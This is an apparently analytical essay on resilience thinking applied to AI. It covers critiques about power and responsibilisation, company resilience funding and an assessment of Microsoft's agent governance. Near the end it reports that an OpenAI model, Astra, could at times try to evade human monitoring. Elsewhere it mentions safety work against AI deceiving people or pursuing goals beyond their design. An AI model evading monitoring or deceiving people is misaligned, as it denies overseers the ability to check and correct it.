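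Keeping a change reversible means making the new arrangement less resilient than it could be. Holling advised managers to keep their options open and avoid irreversible changes. Applied to AI, this might mean contracts that expire unless renewed, or paying staff to keep practising work that machines now do. The owners of an AI system might call such measures wasteful and ask instead for backup data centres and several alternative suppliers, so that the service never stops. These backups would protect hospitals and power stations from a sudden failure, but they would also help the service survive a public decision to switch it off.

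## Does resilience thinking ignore power?

Critics say that resilience thinking encourages researchers to overlook power, the ability to get one's way when others object. When a researcher takes "the system" as the unit of analysis and asks whether it keeps its functions, the analysis leaves out conflicts over who gains, who loses and who decides. For example, whether an AI service with good backups survives a public decision to switch it off depends on power, so an analyst who reports only that the service survived has left out the conflict that explains why. The objection is to the method, so it can apply to researchers who have no wish to help anyone powerful.

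The fish model shows how the omission can make an analysis miss a consequence or a cause. The equation includes the size of the stock but not who catches the fish. If an industrial fleet pushed out the fishers of a nearby village and landed the same catch, the model would show no change, even though the village had lost its livelihood. If the fleet could also persuade the ministry to raise its quota every year, which the villagers never could, the stock itself would be in danger. Even an ecologist who cared only about fish would then make a bad forecast by ignoring the fleet's influence.

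### What the critics argue

The anthropologist Alf Hornborg makes the most sweeping version of the objection, arguing that discussions of social-ecological resilience tend to hide the power relations, conflicting interests and inequalities that largely determine how people use the Earth's surface. His *Zero-Sum World* (2009) discusses environmental load displacement, in which one country's consumption uses up land and resources in another. A country that imports most of its food can let its own forests grow back. If an analyst draws the boundary of the system S at the border, the country looks more resilient every year, although it has only moved the damage to its suppliers.

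Hornborg's best-known idea is machine fetishism. In *Symbolic Technologies*, he takes from Marx the idea that people can overlook an unequal exchange by crediting an object with productive power of its own. According to *Hornborg, Part 3* (2010), a post on an ecological sociology blog, his 2001 book *The Power of the Machine* compares machines to the Inca emperor. The Inca regarded their emperor as the son of the sun god and the generous source of their wealth, though the wealth came from their own work. Similarly, people see a machine as productive in itself and overlook the cheap labour and resources that world trade delivers to its owners.

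AI fits this idea easily. A model that writes a report in seconds seems to do it unaided, because the user does not see the data centre, the electricity or the people who wrote and labelled the training data. This is a good reason to ask who supplies these things and on what terms. It does not show that machines work only because trade is unequal, since a tractor would still plough a field if the people who mined its metal and built it were well paid.

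Hornborg thinks resilience theory has unused potential to challenge power, because a resilience analysis could trace crises back to economic assumptions, such as the belief that global markets give reliable signals. The price of fish, for example, may stay low until shortly before the stock collapses.

The geographers Cote and Nightingale (2012) argue that conventional resilience researchers try to get the facts right so that they can put them into a model. Cote and Nightingale would first ask "whose resilience we are concerned with, and to what end" (quoted in Fabinyi, Evans and Foale 2014, *Social-ecological systems, social diversity, and power*). People often disagree even about whether there is a crisis to manage. Suppose a ministry models how well its benefits office would cope with a failure of its AI system, and measures this by the time taken to process a claim. Claimants might care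 more about how many people the office wrongly refuses. Even if both figures are accurate, the ministry decides which one goes into the model.

Fabinyi and colleagues come from anthropology and political ecology, a field that studies how politics and markets shape people's use of the environment. They find that resilience researchers tend to assume that people's livelihoods and values mainly concern the environment, and to treat a community's members as having the same interests. For example, resilience researchers have often read traditional closures of fishing grounds as ways of managing fish, but other research links these taboos mainly to deaths and feasts. In coastal Ghana, people revere certain forests because ancestors and leaders are buried there, and the forests help to keep social order and manage conflict. An outsider who sees only a conservation scheme will miss who benefits from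 it, and may not understand why it stops working.

Anthropologists had this argument decades earlier. In 1968 Roy Rappaport explained the ritual feasts of a highland society in Papua New Guinea as an adaptation to the environment. In his account, when there were too many pigs, people slaughtered them in a great feast, which restored the balance between pigs, people and land. Critics objected that this approach ignored differences within the group and the markets, colonial rule and poverty that often drove people's behaviour from outside. Fabinyi and colleagues think resilience researchers could have learned from this dispute instead of repeating it.

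Their strongest example is also from Melanesia, the region that includes Papua New Guinea. People there often claim land both by descent and by living on it, and marriage between groups leaves many overlapping claims. When timber, minerals and coastal fish became commodities, these claims deeply divided communities. A researcher who treated each community as a single unit that adapts to its surroundings would have overlooked this conflict and wrongly predicted a collective response, which people were too divided to produce.

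Fabinyi and colleagues observe that when outsiders make the rules for a resource without involving its users, researchers in this tradition describe the trouble mainly as poor compliance. An inspector who finds nurses ignoring an AI scheduling tool could make the same mistake by reporting low adoption, when the nurses' complaint is that nobody asked them about their hours.

Fabinyi and colleagues consider a possible reply from resilience researchers, who can say that conflicts between a system's survival and people's welfare look different on a longer timescale, because a system that destroys its people's values will eventually fail. That may be true of some systems, but some unequal arrangements last for centuries. Even when such a system does fail, people may have lost their livelihoods long before.

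### Does the research really leave power out?

Hornborg's criticism started an argument with contributors to the blog Resilience Science, where Victor Galaz posted about machine fetishism, money and resilience theory in 2009. *Hornborg, Part 4* (2010), from the same sociology blog as the Inca example, describes the two sides as "ships passing in the night". Hornborg said the theory neglects power, and the resilience researchers replied by listing papers that discuss it.

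The post concludes that both were partly right, because a framework is different from a theory of a particular case. Panarchy describes how larger and smaller systems of any kind interact, so it contains no account of power. A researcher who applies it to a real fishery has to identify what drives change there, and many researchers have identified power relations. The post also argues that Hornborg judged the field by its general statements and misread it as a form of functionalism.

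This defence shows only that the framework allows for power, and a framework that broad also lets researchers leave power out. Some of Hornborg's opponents conceded this. In *Governance, complexity, and resilience*, Duit, Galaz and colleagues (2010) wrote that resilience thinking as it stood had "substantial normative and conceptual difficulties" when applied to social systems, though they also thought it promising for understanding rapid changes that link several levels at once. Galaz knew of the problem more than ten years before he led the study of AI and farming.

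Hahn and Nykvist (2017), in *Are adaptations self-organized, autonomous, and harmonious?*, systematically reviewed the literature to test three hypotheses: that researchers treat adaptability as a system's ability to organise itself, without describing actors who have intentions and strategies; that they make value judgements about which adaptations are desirable; and that they increasingly address power and transformation.

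For the first two hypotheses they read 183 papers from 2011 and 2012, when the strongest criticisms were appearing. They counted adaptation as autonomous if a paper described it only as self-organised or as the reaction of simulated people with preset preferences, and as intentional if real actors planned or organised it. About a third of the papers treated adaptation as intentional and 51 per cent as autonomous.

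*Who's got the power?*, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's news article about the review, reports the third but not the 51 per cent, and says that the review found no evidence for the hypothesis. The review refutes the claim that resilience researchers always write as if nobody had intentions, but about half of the papers would support a critic who claimed that they usually do.

The results on value judgements are similar. Hahn and Nykvist classed 59 per cent of the papers as normative, while the Stockholm Resilience Centre puts the share that were explicitly or "vaguely" normative at two-thirds. About a third were descriptive, so adaptability can be studied without presenting it as good. The review found that authors did not generally assume people adapt in harmony. More often, they took conflict for granted without describing it, and called outcomes "desirable" without saying who desired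 them. Hahn and Nykvist think authors should either avoid the word or name the people or agreed goals it refers to.

To test the hypothesis about power and transformation, Hahn and Nykvist counted words in 798 papers published between 2001 and 2015. Only 44 papers, under 6 per cent, mentioned "power" in the title, abstract or keywords, against 198, or about 25 per cent, for "transform". They conclude that researchers were increasingly addressing both, "at least in absolute terms". Because the whole field was growing, the number of papers on either topic could rise while its share of the field fell.

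Both sides can therefore cite the review. Defenders can point to dozens of papers that contradict the critics' generalisation, and critics can point out that more than nine in ten papers did not mention power where readers look first. Neither count is a good measure of how researchers treat power. A paper about landlords who control an irrigation canal may never use the word "power", and another paper may use it only to mean electricity. Whether a paper describes intentional actors is also a poor measure. A paper may describe a river committee carefully planning its response to drought without mentioning the farmers the committee refused to admit.

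Hahn and Nykvist both worked in the field they were assessing, though their counts reflect poorly on it. The gap has not closed everywhere. Fila, Fünfgeld and Lorenz (2024), in *Theorizing power and agency in state-initiated municipal climate change adaptation*, reviewed research on adaptive capacity and still found too little theory about institutions, power and agency in towns' adaptation to climate change.

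### Power as a cause in analyses of AI

A paper about AI can discuss inequality, monopoly and surveillance at length without treating power as a cause. One way to check is to change who controls the technology and resources, keep the technology, resources and shock the same, and see whether the analysis predicts a different outcome. If only the winners change, the paper counts power among the harms but does not use it to explain the outcome.

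Galaz and colleagues partly pass this test, because they explain the simplification of land partly by who profits from automation. But they treat the control of farm data as a separate risk. In their account, a change in who controls the data would affect farmers' incomes but not the loss of diversity.

The two risks can easily be connected. In an invented example, suppose a farmer can plant a field with many crops or with one, and drought comes one year in five. A company supplies the AI system that plans the planting, for a fee of 10 per cent of the harvest but never less than 8.

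| | Many crops | One crop |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 90 | 100 |
| Harvest in a drought | 70 | 20 |
| Average harvest | 86 | 84 |
| Company's average fee | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Farmer's average after the fee | 77.2 | 74.4 |

The farmer does better with many crops, but the company does better with one because the minimum fee protects it from most of the cost of drought. If the farmer can overrule the system, the field stays diverse. If the contract gives the company the final say, the field loses its diversity and the next drought destroys most of the harvest, even though the land, software and weather are the same. Without the minimum fee, the company would earn 8.6 from many crops and 8.4 from one, so it would also prefer many crops, and it would not matter who decided.

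Researchers could look for this effect by comparing farms whose contracts let farmers change the software's settings with similar farms whose contracts don't. If crops became equally uniform on both, control over the software would not be an important cause of the uniformity.

### The country as a unit

National assessments fail the test more clearly. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* lists democracy and state capacity alongside hospital beds, but it does not explain how a change in who governs would alter the value of the beds. Its cyberattack list also omits who owns the models or computers a country depends on.

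If an attack left a country with 70 per cent of its normal electricity, the grid operator could cut everyone's supply by 30 per cent, or keep seven districts in ten fully supplied and leave the other three without power. A national measure of electricity delivered would be 70 per cent in both cases. Which districts keep power may depend on who has friends in the ministry or which companies have priority contracts. The same thing has happened with food. Fabinyi and colleagues cite a study of Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, which found that the city's food system stayed resilient at the expense of affordable food for its most vulnerable people. The researchers found this because they looked for trade-offs between the system and the people in it.

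Political power also affects how much damage the next attack does. If the people in the protected districts choose the government, they have little reason to pay for a stronger grid, so the three districts that lost electricity will be just as exposed as before. A forecast based on the country's average wealth would miss this.

Scoring smaller areas, as Gandhi and his co-authors suggest, would help but would not solve the problem alone, because the average for a city divided between rich and poor can be as misleading as the average for a country. An influential early guide to studying social-ecological systems, which Fabinyi and colleagues quote, told researchers to study groups, such as a small community or a tribe, and not individuals or households. To see who bears a shock and why, an assessor needs to compare households and find out who set the rules for rationing.

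Control over AI raises the same issue between countries. Two countries could have identical scores and hospitals that all use a model from the same foreign company. One has a contract that lets it run its own copy at home, while the other can lose access whenever the company or its home government decides to cut it off. Even if their hospitals had the same number of beds, staff and emergency plans, the two countries could face very different risks. The framework is a prototype about specific attacks, so it didn't need to include disputes over access, but anyone who used its scores as a general measure of resilience to AI would have to add them.

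### Who can repair the damage?

Kasirzadeh treats power as a cause in one part of her account. The feedback loop between surveillance and resistance grows because citizens and government want different things and the government controls the surveillance. If citizens could remove that government, the loop might stop. She says less about how the other harms in her scenario came about. Her argument about lost jobs and propaganda does not depend on which companies own the systems or who profits from them.

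This matters because her conclusion depends on how fast people repair the harms. In the earlier illustration, a shock of 0.3 destroyed system B once harms of 0.05 each had raised its threshold by more than 0.3. If people repair half of the accumulated damage after each harm, the damage never exceeds 0.1 and B can survive the shock indefinitely. But if the companies and officials who benefit from the harms can block most repairs, so that people repair only a tenth of the damage each time, the damage just after the nth harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). That passes 0.3 at the ninth harm, after which the same shock destroys B.

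The two versions have the same harms and the same shock, and differ only in who controls repairs. Such a mechanism would strengthen Kasirzadeh's account by explaining the overall trend towards fragility, which she assumes. It would also make her remedy harder to judge. Central oversight of advanced AI might stop harmful companies from blocking repairs, but if the overseers came to benefit from the harms, nobody else could repair them.

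Narayanan and Kapoor also treat control over AI as a cause of risk, since they warn that a market dominated by a few developers creates single points of failure. They give power less weight in explaining why governments underinvest in resilience, which they attribute to the difficulty of coordinating agencies. A wealthy industry may also oppose resilience measures, in which case better coordination would not be enough.

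"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and his co-authors, goes furthest in this direction, although it does not start from resilience theory. In their account, people's loss of bargaining power causes the later harms.

The table applies the test to each account.

| Account | Who controls models, computing and data | Would a change of control alter the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Galaz and colleagues | Equipment makers may control farm data; large farms gain most | Partly, through farm size and profit |
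| *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* | Not part of the assessment | Hardly |
| Kasirzadeh | Governments, in the surveillance example | Yes for surveillance, but not for most other harms |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Few or many developers, depending on policy | Yes, through single points of failure |
| Kulveit and his co-authors | AI gradually takes over roles that gave people influence | Yes, and this drives the whole argument |

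### Which kind of power?

Critics who want more attention to power disagree about what it is. Hornborg follows Marx in treating military and political power as ultimately subordinate to economic power. *Hornborg, Part 4* instead follows the sociologists Max Weber and Michael Mann, who hold that military, bureaucratic and ideological power often, but not always, serve the economic elite. Studies in the resilience tradition mostly leave the definition to individual researchers, so the meaning of "power" varies between studies.

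If economic power always wins, companies that own the leading AI models should get their way in any serious dispute with a government. If other kinds of power are partly independent of it, a state with courts, police and control over exports might overrule a much richer company. The second view seems more plausible, but it is harder to refute, because an analyst can always name a kind of power that the winner had. Critics find the same fault in explanations that attribute survival to resilience.

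The remedy is again to measure power before the event. An assessor could record how long a hospital would need to switch to another AI supplier, whether its staff may overrule the system, and whether the supplier can withdraw the service without notice. If control matters, then after a supplier fails, hospitals that can switch within a week should lose fewer hours of care than hospitals with similar staff and budgets that are tied to one company. If they lose just as many, the inequality in bargaining power that critics point to does not explain how well hospitals cope with that kind of failure.

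## Does resilience shift responsibility away from AI developers?

When a supplier's AI system fails, the hospital that relies on it has to cope, even if the supplier could easily have prevented the failure. A government that wants resilient hospitals can train their staff to manage without the system, or it can require suppliers to make their systems fail less often. Critics fear that talk of resilience leads governments to choose the training, which teaches people to live with dangers that others create and could reduce. They call this responsibilisation, which means shifting the duty to deal with a risk from those who create or govern it to those exposed to it. An analyst who accurately describes who has power over an AI system could still contribute to this shift by recommending only that everyone else adapt.

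### The charge of neoliberalism

The objection predates its application to AI and comes mainly from critics of neoliberalism, an approach to government that relies on markets and expects people to manage their own risks. In "Genealogies of Resilience" (2011), Jeremy Walker and Melinda Cooper argued that the concept had spread from ecology into finance, development and security because it suited neoliberal thought. (Jeremy Walker is not the ecologist whose definition of resilience most researchers use.) They compared Holling with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that an economy is too complex for any planner to understand, so governments should let order emerge from people's separate decisions. Holling similarly doubted that managers could predict every disturbance to a forest.

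Mark Neocleous made a blunter claim in "Resisting Resilience" (2013), that resilience serves state control and capitalism. Jonathan Joseph's "Resilience as Embedded Neoliberalism" (2013) explains how it might do so. In the summary given by Finkenbusch (2022) in *Resilience as the Policing of Critique*, governments describe the world as full of surprises that nobody can control, which leaves individuals with little to improve except their own responses. Governments then encourage people to be enterprising and rely less on the state. Joseph thinks the state still sets the agenda and makes people follow it, rather than withdrawing. For example, a council might stop maintaining a flood barrier, tell households to buy sandbags, and then inspect their emergency plans.

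Some supporters of resilience come close to confirming this. Judith Rodin's *The Resilience Dividend* (2015), which Finkenbusch cites, holds that responsibility for building resilience "can and must lie in many places and with everyone". After a flood, this principle would make it hard to blame the council for the barrier, because households without sandbags would also be responsible.

### Origins, uses and effects

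Critics make claims about where the idea of resilience came from, how governments use it, and how that use affects people. Evidence about its origin and use does not establish the claimed effects.

Resilience thinking's affinity with Hayek does not determine which policy follows. Suppose a fisheries ministry accepts that nobody can locate the threshold below which a stock collapses. It could conclude that fishers should look after themselves, but it would have at least as much reason to halve the quota to leave a wider margin for error, which is a strong use of state power.

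Political use of the term is better evidence because it shows what officials want to achieve with it. Finkenbusch cites research on British counter-terrorism policy which found that officials used resilience to spread the management of risk among many organisations and the public. But a government that wanted to cut spending might have done so without appealing to resilience. To show that a resilience programme moved responsibility, researchers could compare towns that adopted one with similar towns that did not. If councils in both groups cut spending on flood barriers by 10 per cent, and households paid the same share of the damage, the programme probably did not cause the shift. Deeper cuts in the towns with the programme would make the critics' case much stronger.

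Finkenbusch reports that Ben Anderson and Delf Rothe both object to assuming from the outset that resilience is part of neoliberalism, and that researchers now often treat the link as an open empirical question. *The Evolution of Resilience* (2020) calls the neoliberal critique "too narrow" and recommends examining how each programme works in its own setting. It also concedes that governments apply resilience unevenly across citizens, which may deepen inequality. These objections count against a general verdict on resilience, but they don't clear any particular programme.

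Finkenbusch accepts the neoliberal critique of programmes that push risks and market rules onto people. He thinks it is weaker elsewhere, because resilience thinking did not arise as any one group's political project. He also tries to explain why criticism has done so little to slow the spread of resilience thinking. Walker and Cooper had suggested that resilience absorbs its critics. Finkenbusch explains that critics usually expose claims to complete knowledge, while advocates of resilience already say that all knowledge is partial and local.

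An AI programme could absorb criticism in this way. Suppose residents complain that a city's plan for AI-related job losses ignores what they know about their neighbourhood. The city invites them to a workshop and adds their knowledge to the plan. The plan improves, but nobody at the workshop discusses whether the city should have bought the software that replaced the workers.

Finkenbusch proposes the approach of the sociologist Luc Boltanski, which starts from the grievances of people in particular situations. Social scientists then help them compare their experiences and find common causes. If people in ten towns each think they were unlucky to lose a benefit claim, a comparison might show that all ten councils use the same company's model. They could then make demands of the company, which would help them more than courses on coping with rejection. The proposal depends on researchers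 getting access to the cases, which companies and councils may refuse.

### What companies fund in the name of resilience

The objection is stronger for AI, because companies build it and could build it differently. Several of them also pay for programmes to help society cope with it.

In May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund to improve understanding of AI among voters and vulnerable communities. Voters who learn about AI-made fakes still have to spot the fakes themselves. Developers could reduce that work by refusing requests for fakes of real candidates, although no developer can stop people making fakes with another company's tools. A fund like this therefore counts as responsibilisation only if the education replaces something the developers could have done themselves.

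The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, works on a much bigger scale. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, writing as chair of its board, describes a $25 billion commitment to "curing diseases and AI resilience". The Foundation's website assigns the sum to the same two programmes. Neither source gives the share for resilience, so they do not support Woollaston's claim that the whole pledge goes to it.

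The sums announced so far do not settle the question. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the resilience programme, which he leads, was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and that the OpenAI Foundation had announced its first $100 million for life sciences. Together these are less than 1 per cent of $25 billion. The Foundation disbursed only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At the 2025 rate, $25 billion would last about 600 years. Taylor expects the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but that also covers jobs and community programmes.

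Zaremba's programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The work on model safety is meant to stop systems from deceiving people or pursuing goals beyond their design, which Bernardi and colleagues would classify as changing the AI rather than adapting to it. Because the programme funds this work alongside adaptation, it is poor evidence that resilience displaces prevention. Zaremba also plans to spend heavily on defences for organisations that cannot afford their own, which is close to the opposite of leaving people to look after themselves.

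Other parts of the Foundation's statements fit the critics' description better. Taylor writes of challenges that "inevitably arise from more capable AI". Some challenges may be inevitable once a more capable system exists, but its developer still decides when to release it and with what safeguards. Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added hydrants, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and codes. Building codes generally bind builders whether or not they agree. Zaremba lists independent research, public infrastructure, industry coordination and new expertise as things AI will require. The list omits legal duties on developers, although, judging by his own examples, such duties seem to have done much to make fire and electricity safer.

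EconoTimes reports that a restructuring left the Foundation in control of OpenAI's commercial business, and values its interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation can therefore reduce some risks at their source as well as by making grants. But it has less to give away if the company's value falls, so a rule that protected the public by slowing OpenAI down could shrink the Foundation's budget for protecting the public in other ways. This gives the Foundation and its grantees a reason to dislike such a rule, though it doesn't show that the incentive has influenced any decision.

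A developer can also fund other people's defences without owing them anything. According to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026), Anthropic plans to give 5 per cent of the company to a new fund, which might make payments to groups whose work AI disrupts. If the company is eventually worth $2 trillion, the fund would hold $100 billion. That could help far more people than most lawsuits would. But a displaced worker cannot demand payment from a charitable fund as an injured customer can sue a manufacturer, and the donor decides who counts as affected.

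### Assessing the companies themselves

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that talk of resilience may make technology seem inevitable, and that it "passes responsibility onto downstream actors", who then have to adjust. They keep the concept but use it to assess companies. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* scored a country's readiness so that developers could take it into account, whereas Simons and colleagues measure how a company's decisions make a country more or less ready.

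Simons and colleagues apply the idea to companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not those companies trained the underlying models. AI agents are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. Simons and colleagues based 14 indicators on risk-management recommendations for AI agents from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They added two more because the recommendations barely covered background vulnerability or lasting improvements to society's defences. They then searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 passages that matched an indicator.

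| Capacity | What the indicators cover | Main findings on Microsoft's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (4 indicators) | Reach of the agents, their autonomy, human-like descriptions of them, limits on their use | Ambitions to move from assistants to "digital workers"; many high-risk uses trigger internal review, not a ban |
| Coping (4) | Stopping agents, logging their actions, sending risky decisions to people, repairing harm | Strong on logging; no commitment to compensate people whom agents harm |
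| Adaptive (6) | Agents' identities, incident disclosure, rewards for finding flaws, risk thresholds, capability tests, outside testers | Strong on identity and testing; thin on incident disclosure |
| Transformative (2) | Defensive tools for others, controls for customers | Well covered, often through products that Microsoft sells |

Microsoft's documents covered resilience measures most strongly where the measure was also a product or helped to sell one. Coverage was weakest where a commitment could cost the company money or limit its freedom, as with fixed red lines, emergency shutdown, and help for people harmed. For example, Microsoft's policy for models at its highest level of risk calls for further review and mitigation but does not rule out deployment. The documents also leave customers with much of the responsibility for using agents safely. In one case, Microsoft could have removed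 the option to build an agent that anyone can use without logging in, but instead it warns customers when they design such an agent and again when they publish it.

This is the most direct evidence on responsibilisation by an AI company, but it covers only what one company published. Simons and colleagues stress that a practice missing from the documents may still exist, and that they could not check whether Microsoft carries out the practices it describes. They have not yet tested whether a second reader would classify the passages in the same way. They write in their summary that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, yet their detailed evidence includes checks that stop an agent's risky actions while the agent is running.

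They also suggest that the amount of evidence for an indicator could show where good governance coincides with a company's commercial interests. Their own results are a reason not to rely on this, because a company can write a lot about thresholds without promising to stop at one. Risk thresholds had more matching passages than any other indicator, 25 in all, but the missing red lines were among the main gaps.

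More fundamentally, the framework rewards some of the behaviour it was designed to expose. Under one indicator, a company gets credit for giving customers tools to configure, monitor and constrain their agents. These tools are valuable when only the customer has the relevant knowledge, such as which employees should see the payroll. But when the company could make the safe setting the default, leaving the controls to customers also shifts the blame for failures to them. An assessor could separate the cases by asking who could most easily have prevented a given failure, and whether the company left that task to somebody else.

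Simons and colleagues propose testing whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. The test would also have to track who paid for the damage. A company might record few incidents because its contracts make customers bear the losses.

### Does adaptation displace prevention?

Responsibilisation does the most damage if helping people cope leads developers or governments to do less to prevent harm. This could happen even when everyone is reasonable. For example, suppose there is a 0.2 chance that criminals use an AI model to attack a group of hospitals, causing a loss of 100. The developer can halve the chance by spending 6 on safeguards, and the hospitals can halve the loss by spending 4 on backups.

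| | Developer pays | Hospitals pay | Hospitals' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Safeguards only | 6 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Backups only | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

Once the hospitals have backups, the safeguards cost 6 and prevent a further loss of only 5, so a government that considered only the total cost would drop them. Adaptation would then replace prevention. Compared with safeguards alone, the total cost would fall from 16 to 14, but the burden on the hospitals, which are exposed to the risk, would rise from 10 to 14, while the developer's would fall from 6 to nothing.

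If the developer paid for the backups, the hospitals' burden would be 10, the same as with safeguards alone, and the developer would save 2. This is the best argument for company-funded resilience, but it holds only if the grant covers the full cost of the backups. A grant of 1 would leave the hospitals with a burden of 13.

Higher stakes change the result. If a successful attack would cause a loss of 200, the total is 26 with safeguards only, 24 with backups only and 20 with both. Using both gives the lowest total whenever the loss is above 120. Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt and also want controls on the most capable models, so their position is strongest for severe harms. Backups are no reason to relax safeguards against a harm from which nobody could recover.

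This dispute is older in climate policy. Some environmentalists once avoided discussing adaptation because they feared it would weaken the pressure to cut emissions, and in 1992 Al Gore described faith in our ability to adapt as a kind of laziness. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to both cutting emissions and adapting. This doesn't show whether preparing for a warmer climate has weakened efforts to cut emissions, because nobody can observe what governments would have cut if they had never discussed adaptation. Climate change raises the same question of fairness, since many of the countries that most need to adapt have emitted very little. In 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund to help vulnerable countries with losses from climate change.

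Displacement is easier to detect in AI than in climate policy. Emissions come from billions of people, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and many of them publish their safety commitments. Researchers could record each company's safety limits before it announces a resilience programme, then check whether it relaxes them more than companies without such a programme do.

A promise of adaptation may do more harm than adaptation itself. According to Simons and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that individual organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread. Suppose a shared warning system costs 10 and is worth 1 to each of 30 hospitals. It is worth 30 in total, but no hospital would buy it alone. If a government relaxes safeguards because it expects hospitals to prepare, and they then fail to, the outcome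 is the first row of the table, with a loss of 20. This underinvestment supports the critics' view that leaving each person or organisation responsible for its own resilience is bad policy. It also supports public funding or a compulsory levy on developers, either of which is compatible with building resilience.

### Resilience alongside limits

Simons and colleagues write that technology companies have adopted the word "resilience" in promotional material about their philanthropy and their opposition to regulation. They cite an OpenAI policy paper from April 2026, but they make this point only in passing and quote no examples, so it gives little idea of how common the practice is.

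OpenAI was more specific in February 2026, when it called "democratisation, 'AI resilience,' and iterative deployment" essential, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Iterative deployment means releasing a series of systems and learning from how people use them. Democratisation and iterative deployment both give more people access to AI, so resilience appears here as part of a case for release. But OpenAI made the statement while giving $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, which a British government institute had created. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, so it is a form of prevention.

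The same combination appeared in September. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders* reports that OpenAI announced the $1 billion programme alongside Astra, which it described as its most capable model yet and said could at times try to evade human monitoring. A critic could say that OpenAI was paying to protect people from a danger it was adding to. A supporter could reply that criminals will get comparable models from somebody, so hospitals and utilities need help whatever any one company does.

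The reply is a reasonable argument for funding defence, but it justifies releasing a model only if rivals are so close behind that withholding it would give defenders little extra time. A developer that cites resilience as a reason to release a model could therefore say how long it expects its lead to last, which defences will be ready by then, and what it will do if they are not.
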